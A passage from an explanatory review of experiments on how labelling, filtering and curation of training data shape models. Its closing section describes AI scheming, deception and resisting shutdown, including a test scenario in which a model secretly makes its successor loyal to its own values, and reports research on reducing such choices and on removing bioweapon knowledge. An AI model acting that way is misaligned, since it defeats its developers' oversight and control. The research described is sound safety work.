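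That comparison gives some support to Ng's view that work on data often helps more than work on models, but it involves only one pair of models. The comment results were also noisy, and the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant in every test. The researchers had picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than on a real forum. Even so, only 3.5% of comments got significantly different labels under the two conditions, compared with 37.8% of meals. The researchers also recruited the groups in successive batches instead of assigning each person at random, although the gap remained when they controlled for the annotators' age and gender.

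Changing the question had a more predictable effect than changing the layout, because it shifted the labels in one direction and the models' predictions shifted the same way. Tests with factual labels could have hidden the problem, since they would have counted the extra flags as correct. If the forum's owners want to enforce its rules, they would do better to ask annotators whether a comment breaks those rules than whether it contains obscene language. Balagopalan and colleagues give Perspective API as an example of factual labels used to enforce rules about toxic content.

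### Clues that annotators leave behind

In some datasets, annotators write the examples themselves. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). To build the two best-known datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a first sentence and asked them to write a second sentence of each kind.

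Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, although the correct label depends on both. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would be right about 34% of the time. On MultiNLI it was right 52% to 54% of the time, against about 35% for guessing.

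The classifier worked because crowdworkers, who want to write quickly, reuse a few shortcuts. Words like "nobody" and "never" are strong signs of a contradiction, and so is "cat", probably because so many of the photographs that SNLI's first sentences describe show dogs. Neutral sentences tend to be longer, often because the writer added a reason or purpose. Entailed sentences tend to be short and vague. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

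The paper traces some of these word patterns to a single example in SNLI's instructions. For the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailments, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" were typical of neutral sentences. This explanation is plausible but is an inference, because nobody in the study collected sentences under different instructions for comparison.

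The researchers then tested whether leading models also used the clues. They split each test set into easy examples, which the simple classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the figures were about 87% and 64%. The published score of 86.5% on SNLI had therefore partly measured skill at spotting clues. But the model had also learned something about how the two sentences relate, because it got most of the hard examples right even though the clues in them usually point to the wrong answer.

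Models learn to use artifacts in the training sentences as clues to the label. The same clues raise their scores on test sentences written under the same instructions, so the problem doesn't show in the scores. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) therefore tests models on datasets other than the one they were trained on, and proposes a training method that reduces the bias without new data.

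Removing the examples that contain these clues can create new problems. If a dataset maker deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a false clue that a sentence is neutral or entailed. Deleting all the easy examples would also remove real lessons, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Each sentence is correctly labelled, but some clues appear too often with one label. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels, varying the instructions, or running a classifier during collection to flag tricks that writers overuse. Dataset makers have to do most of this while people are still writing the examples.

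### Three ways to pick the same kind of photograph

Rebuilding the ImageNet test set changed only the models' scores, because the researchers tested existing models on new photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a decade of tuning on one test set had produced models that were good at that test and little else. If so, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new set, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Across the models tested, each percentage point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. This does not explain why every model did worse on the new set.

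The team searched Flickr for candidate photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They showed the candidates to crowdworkers in grids of 48 and asked which ones contained a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The team also included original test photographs in the grids, and these had an average selection frequency of 0.71. They then built three test sets of 10,000 photographs each from the candidates and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

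| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of frequencies in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Sample from those that at least 70% of workers picked | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten most often picked in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. That is about the spread between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet (the 2012 model that began the series) and a few models tuned to match it. The models keep their ranking, so the choice of rule matters little for picking the best available classifier, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether a classifier is accurate enough to use.

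The largest drop came from the first rule, which was puzzling because matching the frequencies was supposed to make the new set as hard as the old one. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed most of the drop to the small number of workers per photograph. They compare the problem to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains 100,000 fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, about 98 of the fair ones will come up heads every time. Their results will be identical to those of the coins in the first pile, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

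Selection frequencies from ten workers are similarly rough. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most of the confusing photographs, while the Flickr pool still contained many. When eight of ten workers pick a photograph from the pool, there is a fair chance that a larger group would have picked it less often. This is less likely for an original ImageNet photograph with the same result. Matching the two sets on measured frequencies therefore fills the new one with photographs that are harder to classify than those frequencies suggest.

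Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which the true frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. With n workers per photograph, the frequencies in the new set follow a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × the original distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × the unfiltered pool

If α and β are both 2, using ten workers gives a set that is 71% what its makers intended and 29% unfiltered pool. With forty workers, 9% is still unfiltered. The bias shrinks as the number of workers grows, but it doesn't vanish at any realistic number.

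To measure the bias in the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers look at each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, which had been slightly ahead in the first measurement. They also repeated the matching with only five of the earlier workers per photograph, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

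Recht and colleagues correctly guessed that the new photographs were slightly harder. But the drop is much weaker evidence than it first seemed that models fail whenever someone carefully repeats the original procedure. Kern and colleagues suggest that poor documentation may have made the rebuild difficult. This might account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but better records would not have removed the sampling error, which came from asking ten people instead of several hundred.

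### Preference labels for language models

The experiments so far trained classifiers. Recent experiments have found similar effects in the ratings and preferences that developers use in post-training.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. Raters used five-point scales for several qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then adapted seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, to different versions of these ratings. They mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shifts a model towards the answers people rated higher and away from those they rated lower. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores agreed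 with those of human experts 85% of the time.

The raters' demographics had a modest effect on the models. Women rated the same answers as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on an equal number of men's ratings. Conservative participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on conservative participants' ratings scored 0.049 lower on emotional awareness than models trained on liberal participants' ratings, and models trained on Black participants' ratings scored 0.046 lower than models trained on White participants' ratings. A likely reason is that training changes a model less when the ratings are already favourable.

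The format of the ratings mattered more. With five-point ratings, training lowered the toxicity score by 0.242. When the researchers collapsed the ratings to "agree" and "disagree" and left out the neutral ones, the reduction was 0.198. The biggest differences came from how they dealt with disagreement between raters, which occurred for about 85% of the items:

| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity score |
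|---|---|
| All of them | 0.242 |
| The average for each item | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first rater's only | 0.146 |
| Only items on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The last row is weak evidence for this, because dropping about 85% of the items leaves little to learn from. The comparison between the average and the first rater's answer is more convincing. Both use a single rating per item, yet averaging did much better, so the extra raters must have helped. This may be because the average reflects minority views, as Ali and colleagues believe, or just because it has less random error than one person's rating.

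The same study varied the training algorithm. On a dataset that combined both qualities, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model's better attempts at the same prompt, lowered it by only 0.020. The difference of 0.139 is about three times the effect of moving from two-point to five-point ratings, but smaller than the effect of keeping all ratings instead of only the unanimous ones. Whether data or algorithms appear to matter more in this experiment therefore depends on which results are compared.

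Wording can also affect preference labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a simple driving game on a grid, with one point for each coin, 50 for reaching the goal and a penalty of one for each move. The participants then compared pairs of short routes, and an algorithm estimated the game's point values from their choices alone. This required an assumption about how people choose. The algorithm could assume that they prefer the route that collects more points, or that they prefer the route with better decisions, even if those decisions haven't earned points yet.

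The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices towards routes with more points by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted them towards better decisions, but by too little to be statistically significant. The algorithm learned to drive nearly perfectly more often from the answers to either reworded question than from the neutral answers, as long as it made the matching assumption. Everyone had learned the same point values, so the difference came from how people expressed their preferences.

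The effect was hard to control. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, a question written to bring answers closer to one assumption brought them significantly closer to a different one. Separately, people trained to judge routes by points collected made choices that followed that assumption much more closely, but the algorithm learned worse driving from those choices. The study had nine or ten people per group and did not test the driving results statistically, so it is better evidence that wording affects preference data than of how large the effect is. The study also used a grid game, and the difference between the assumptions mostly disappears when people compare single answers from a chatbot.

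### Language models as label checkers

Dataset makers increasingly use language models to label examples or check labels. In 2023, Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether language models were also sensitive to the layout and order of an annotation task. Research on automatic checking has concentrated instead on finding the mistakes that people made.

In *CuratorMAS*, Zhang and Feng (2026) built a team of language-model agents that inspects a dataset, looks up quality criteria online, runs checks and writes rules for removing bad examples. They tested it on 3,000 photographs from CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowdworkers. At the start, 39.7% of the labels were wrong. After the agents removed 1,543 photographs, 3.6% of the remaining labels were wrong, compared with 9.4% when the language model GPT-5.4 was just asked whether each example was mislabelled. Classifiers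 trained on datasets the agents had cleaned gained up to 8.88 percentage points in F1, a score lowered by both false alarms and misses.

The agents had more trouble with 3,000 news articles labelled by topic, where they reduced the error rate from 19.8% to 10.6% and missed nearly half the mistakes. GPT-5.4 alone left an error rate of 15.1%, and a much simpler method that removes the examples with the highest training penalty left 11.3%. Topics may be harder to check because they overlap. For example, an article about a software company's profits could reasonably count as business or technology.

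Wrong labels therefore still harm models, and language models can now remove many of them cheaply. But removal is also a form of selection. In catching 1,137 mislabelled photographs, the agents also discarded 406 correctly labelled ones, more than a fifth of the correctly labelled total. If those were mainly unusual pictures, such as a cat seen from behind, the cleaned dataset would have fewer errors but also less variety.

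Unlike the question of whether a photograph shows a cat, the question of whether a comment is abusive often has no right answer. Kern and colleagues did not treat any of their five versions of the labels as correct, so a program that "corrected" those labels would mostly replace the annotators' judgement with its own predictions.

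## Experiments that change the text a language model learns from

Developers usually discard most of the text they collect for pretraining, and researchers have tested how the choice of what to keep changes the resulting models.

### From web pages to training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive would store a thread from the forum as HTML, the code a browser uses to draw a page. Menus, advertisements and "reply" buttons would surround the comments, so developers first have to extract the readable text. Makers of public datasets have usually picked one extraction program and run it on every page.

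In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular text extractors on the same pages and applied the same filters to each result. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, 61% passed in only one. Models trained on the three versions scored similarly on general benchmarks but very differently on questions about tables. When pages with tables made up 20% of the training data, a model with 7 billion weights answered 11.9% of these questions correctly if the text came from resiliparse, which keeps tables, and 1.6% if it came from jusText, which usually deletes them. Developers can also pool the pages that pass the filters from all three extractors, which gave Li and colleagues up to 71% more text at about the same general benchmark scores.

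Filters then remove most of the extracted text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several standard filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much each one left:

| Filter | What it removes | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier considers unlikely to be in English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
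| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two uses of words like "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, plus whatever fails similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Everything above, plus duplicates and pages that a quality classifier rejects | 2.1% |

The last two rows show the complete pipelines used to build well-known public datasets. Even simple rules have side effects. For example, the stop-word rule can remove price lists and computer code along with gibberish.

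A quality classifier scores each page, and developers keep the pages that pass a threshold. Google's classifier for PaLM scored pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Developers of more recent pipelines often use a large language model to rate some pages and train a smaller model to predict those ratings, as *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes. These ratings are labels too, but they determine which text the final language model learns from rather than what it should answer.

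Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of pages, which would otherwise count several times in the average penalty. Finally, developers decide how much of the training text should come from web pages, books, computer code and other sources.

### Changing the filters, the sources and the date

In 2023, developers still chose many of these settings by intuition and precedent. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested some of them by pretraining 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. They started from two public datasets, C4 (filtered web text from 2019) and the Pile (a combination of 22 sources). For each model they changed the filter, the mix of sources or the date of collection. They then fine-tuned the models on each benchmark's training examples and compared their scores.

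For quality they used the PaLM classifier, and for toxicity they used Perspective API. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the best or the least toxic text. These are some of the results for C4, averaged over a large set of question-answering benchmarks:

| Text removed | Text left | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, stricter threshold | 73% | +1.2% |
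| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic, stricter threshold | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing about a quarter of the text raised scores when the removed text was low-quality and lowered them when it was toxic, so the amount of text can't explain these results.

Quality filtering also made the models produce more toxic text. A quality classifier favors good writing, which can be offensive. In the Pile, books had some of the highest quality scores but also the most profanity and sexual content. A violent novel can therefore pass a quality filter that rejects a harmless but badly written advertisement. This probably explains only part of the increase, since removing the highest-quality text also made the models more toxic. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score is too crude to predict the effects of a filter.

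Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, because a model learns both to write abuse and to recognise it from examples. The filter also removes useful material that contains some offensive language. Removing books, about 7% of the Pile, lowered toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering scores by 2.7%. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data from which the least toxic text had been removed. If the forum's owners build their detector on a pretrained model, they should therefore prefer one trained on plenty of abusive text.

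One weakness of the toxicity results is that Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the models' output, so any kind of abuse it fails to detect would stay in the training text and go uncounted in the output. Later work also complicates the trade-off. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that adding text from the forum 4chan made a model more toxic at first but easier to detoxify afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against toxic tendencies.

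Removing medical papers from the Pile lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%. Surprisingly, removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing the Common Crawl portion lowered them by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that they contain much of the information in the academic sources.

To study the effect of the data's age, they built versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They tested the resulting models on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, with separate training and test examples for each year. Each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered performance by an average of 0.41 percentage points, even after fine-tuning on all of a task's training examples. Each year between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered it by 2.84 points. The loss was greater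 when the test was newer than the pretraining data, but models trained on 2022 data also did worse than models trained on older data on tests from the Obama years.

Fine-tuning doesn't undo this, probably because it covers so little. A few thousand recent headlines can teach a model to sort headlines by topic, but they mention only some of the people, events and expressions that will appear in the test. For the rest, the model has to rely on pretraining. This would also fit the finding that pretraining date had no clear effect on a much smaller model, with 20 million weights, which may have been too small to learn such details.

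Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models on almost as many datasets, so they had little room to repeat runs and measure how much scores vary by chance. The toxicity results are still fairly convincing, because scores fell steadily as the filter became stricter. The differences between the quality thresholds are smaller and less regular, so they are weak evidence that removing 9% of the text is better than removing 27%.

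### Predicting the best recipe from small models

Developers can't afford to train a full-size model on every data recipe they are considering, so they usually train small models and assume that the best recipe for those will also be best for the large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often this is true for 25 recipes, including popular datasets, versions without code or Reddit posts, several quality filters, and blends of two datasets. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. This makes 1,050 models, though they stopped most of the second and third runs early for sizes below 1 billion.

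They measured success by decision accuracy. Let y be a recipe's average score over the three largest models, and ŷ its score with a small model. For every pair of recipes A and B, they checked whether the small model picks the right winner:

decision accuracy = (number of pairs in which ŷ_A − ŷ_B has the same sign as y_A − y_B) / (number of pairs)

Suppose three recipes get these scores:

| Recipe | Small model (ŷ) | Large models (y) |
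|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 52 |
| B | 42 | 50 |
| C | 38 | 47 |

The small model correctly ranks A and B above C but wrongly ranks B above A, so its decision accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. Guessing would give 50% on average. The measure weights all pairs equally, although some mistakes matter more than others. Here the single mistake leads the developers to choose B instead of A, which loses them two points.

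Models with 150 million weights reached a decision accuracy of about 80%. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so this means about 240 correct predictions and 60 wrong ones. That is good accuracy for the compute used. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per weight at every size, so a model with 15% of the large model's weights needs only about 0.15², or 2%, of its compute. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes to the large one, and none beat ranking the recipes at one small size.

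Part of the remaining 20% comes from chance. For some recipes, scores on most benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even at the largest size. Suppose two recipes both vary this much, with normally distributed errors, and one is truly 1 point better. Comparing one run of each would pick the wrong recipe about 36% of the time, and averaging three runs of each would reduce this to 27%. If the true difference were 5 points, one run of each would be wrong only about 4% of the time. Small experiments are therefore better for rejecting bad recipes than for choosing between the best few, although averaging over ten benchmarks helps. The same arithmetic applies to any paper that reports a one-point gain from a single run.

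The rankings of recipes can also change with model size. For example, a strict filter may help a small model that can absorb only a little text but limit a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves for two recipes cross as models grew, but they couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise.

All ten benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and small models could predict the results on some much more easily than on others. They predicted the results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with very little compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no model much smaller than the target models predicted better than chance. One problem is that accuracy ignores partial progress. If a better recipe raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 0.1 to 0.3 while a wrong answer stays at 0.4, the model's score doesn't change. Using the probability of the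 right answer instead raised decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks from roughly chance to 80%, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. These experiments also don't show whether small models can predict which recipe gives better essays, safer advice or fewer invented facts.

### When the best recipe changes

Magnusson and colleagues gave all models of the same size identical training settings, so only the data differed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this comparison can be misleading because developers tune a real model's settings to suit its data. The most important setting is the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. Wang and colleagues trained small models on DCLM-Baseline and on a version with stricter deduplication. The original produced better models at one common learning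 rate, but the stricter version produced better ones at a slightly higher rate.

A single training step shows how this can happen. Let g be the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the text used for testing, H the curvature of the test penalty, and η the learning rate. One step changes the test penalty by approximately

−η g_val·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The first term is the improvement from moving in a useful direction, and the second is the damage from overshooting. Suppose g_val·g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 30 for A and 10 for B. At η = 0.01 the penalty falls by 0.0085 with A and 0.0075 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.04 it falls by 0.016 with A and 0.024 with B, so B looks better.

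Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models with a very low learning rate, typically 10 to 100 times lower than usual. These models perform worse, but the second term almost disappears, so they are more reliable for comparing data. In tests with 23 recipes, the rankings from small models at normal learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with those from a larger model tuned separately for each recipe. At low learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for small models from three families. The larger models had at most a billion weights, and the training of each made only one pass through its data.

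The advantage of filtering also depends on how much compute is available. Mohri and colleagues trained models on the unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens and on its five filtered versions, making many passes over the text. Most of the filters improved the smallest model, which had 15 million weights, however long it trained. But with enough training, models with 330 million weights or more predicted ordinary text best when they had learned from the unfiltered sample.

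This result is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which quality filtering helped. Filtering helps when compute is scarce because training on bad pages uses steps that could have gone to good ones. With plenty of compute, the model can train on all the good pages repeatedly, and the bad ones still contain some information it hasn't seen. Large enough models even benefited from extra web pages with their words in random order. A shuffled page that contains both "France" and "Paris" can still teach a model something about France.

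Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the whole of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text would beat training on text that passes the RefinedWeb filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest pretraining runs, so developers still have good reason to filter. They also extrapolated a very long way, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion. Their experiments mainly measured how well models predict text, so they don't show whether a model trained on everything would be pleasant or safe to use.

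Outside language modelling, a recipe can fail to transfer even between models of similar size. *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 standard curation recipes on combinations of biological datasets and models. On one dataset of single-cell measurements, the recipe that ranked first for one model ranked eleventh for another. On average, the recipes did no better than choosing a random half of the data. Balancing the classes, for example, can help a model that neglects rare cell types, but is redundant or harmful for a model whose training already gives them extra weight. These models differ much more than most language models do, which may be why rankings transferred better in the experiments with text.

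### Recipes written by AI agents

If the best recipe depends on the model, the compute and the training settings, developers need to search again when these change. AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote cleaning instructions for eight categories of academic web text. One model looked for problems in 100 documents, a second wrote instructions for fixing them, a third applied the instructions to 500 documents, and a fourth rated a sample of the results from 1 to 10. The system repeated this 30 times per category and used the best-rated instructions to clean 672 billion tokens, which left 504 billion.

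Mi and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion weights on either the raw or the cleaned text. The average score on 18 benchmarks rose from 40.2 with the raw text to 44.1 with the cleaned text. A lower-rated set of instructions from the same search gave an average of only 41.2, so the ratings seem to have been informative.

However, almost 90% of the net gain came from four multiple-choice benchmarks on which the model trained on raw text had scored close to chance. The score rose from 27.5 to 46.1 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but only from 25.3 to 26.7 on TriviaQA, where models must produce the answer themselves. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions, not from learning more facts. A developer looking only at the average would also miss a drop from 65.3 to 62.2 on HellaSwag, which is about everyday activities. Mi and colleagues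 suspect that the cleaning removed informal language.

Other agents train a model after each attempt and use its score to decide what to try next. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave general coding agents ten attempts each to choose 10,000 examples from a set of 665,000 for teaching a model to answer questions about images. Random selections gave an average score of 31.9, two published selection methods gave 33.2 and 33.3, and the best agent averaged 33.7. Training on all the examples gave 37.1.

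The agents could see their scores on the final benchmarks after each of ten attempts, and their result was the best of the ten. Some of their lead over random selection is therefore luck, since the best of ten random selections scored 32.5. Once a mixture worked, the agents mostly adjusted its proportions, and only 27% of the best agent's attempts used a new kind of method. Giving that agent a list of strategies or research papers didn't raise its best score. When Kang and colleagues required it to adapt a published method each time, 67% of its attempts used a new kind of method, and its best selection scored 34.9. That was higher than the two published methods scored with ten times as many examples, but the average over sessions rose only to 34.0.

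Li and colleagues also found that their agents drew conclusions that were far too general. One agent tried balancing the classes in data it had already filtered for reliability. The score fell slightly, and the agent decided that balancing doesn't work, although it had tested balancing only with that filter. The researchers then made the agents keep notes and predict the score before each experiment, so that a wrong prediction would prompt them to reconsider. This improved results in 47 of 48 comparisons, covering biological models and the post-training of language models. Each attempt still takes a complete training run, which is practical for a small biological model but not for a large language model. For pretraining, agents will have to rely on small models, as human developers do, or on ratings of the text itself.

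## Experiments on safety-relevant behaviour

Most of the pretraining experiments so far scored models on knowledge and reasoning. Developers also need to know whether a model will deceive its users, resist shutdown or help someone make a weapon. They have mostly dealt with such behaviour in post-training, but researchers have recently begun to test how much of it depends on the pretraining text.

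### Text about AI

Novels, news reports and research papers contain many descriptions of AI systems that lie, seek power or turn on their makers. Language models learn from this text, and developers then train them to act as AI assistants. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that models may pick up expectations about how AI systems behave and then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

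*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used keyword lists to remove most documents about AI, including stories about hostile machines. This removed 8% to 9% of the documents, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining ones. The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly when a lot was at stake, and the other's showed them behaving well.

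The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one of them, the model is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the values its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The remaining 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

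| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. Adding bad examples made little difference to the matching questions and none to the held-out ones. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51% doesn't show a preference for bad behaviour. The evidence that real web text about AI makes models worse therefore comes mainly from the model trained on little of it. That model may have done better because its training text contained little about misbehaving machines, but the keyword lists also removed a great deal of harmless writing about AI.

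All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Given a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

The model trained on the misaligned examples also did better than the ordinary model after post-training, which doesn't fit the theory well. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has already learned to represent, much as 4chan text made a model easier to detoxify in the earlier experiment. But when they added misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm survived post-training. They don't have a clear explanation for this difference.

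Aligned examples also worked well when added only in the last 1% of pretraining. This took about a tenth as much synthetic text, and the misalignment rate after post-training was just two percentage points higher than when the examples were added throughout. Developers could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating most of its training. With either timing, average scores on seven tests of ability fell by only 2 to 4 points.

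It is harder to judge how well these results predict real behaviour. Each synthetic document started from a test question, so the training almost taught the models the answers to those questions. Simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the results on the held-out questions, but the same language model wrote them, in the same format and from the same kind of literature. The models may have learned to recognise which of two options an AI safety researcher would prefer. That doesn't guarantee that a model will choose the same action during a long task when nobody has spelled out the alternatives. The 6.9-billion-weight models weren't capable enough for tests of that kind. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, so chance might explain a rise from 45% to 51%, though it is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%.

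Later studies have had mixed results with similar documents, according to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about a model's intended principles improved its behaviour in agentic tests, and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues found weaker effects when a model had to resist active pressure.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

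Tice and colleagues achieved more by adding good examples than by removing text, but removal looks much more promising for dangerous factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford removed documents related to biological weapons before training. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training.

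The filter had two stages. A language model extracted technical terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the dataset without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. Because it checked so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. They accepted losing some harmless biology in order to miss less of the hazardous material.

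They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights and tested them on questions about related but fairly harmless biology. The standard test contained clues like those that crowdworkers left in the sentence-pair datasets. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one, and in a version that scored each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not clearly decline.

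The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject, the models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards in the other models. This is probably because post-training mostly suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

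This durability has limits. The extra training used less than 0.1% as much text as pretraining, and a group that can train for 100 steps can probably train for many more. The researchers think finding good text would be a bigger obstacle, since the research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. A filtered model answered well when given the abstract, because the filter had removed only facts about one subject, and the model had still learned from the rest of its training text how to find answers in a passage. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the filter removed. This could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights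 private, since the company could give trusted biologists access to a reference library and withhold it from everyone else.

A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. It worked well with filtering, but no combination held up when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied the text. Adding documents with deliberately false biology didn't improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them to recognise plausible answers.

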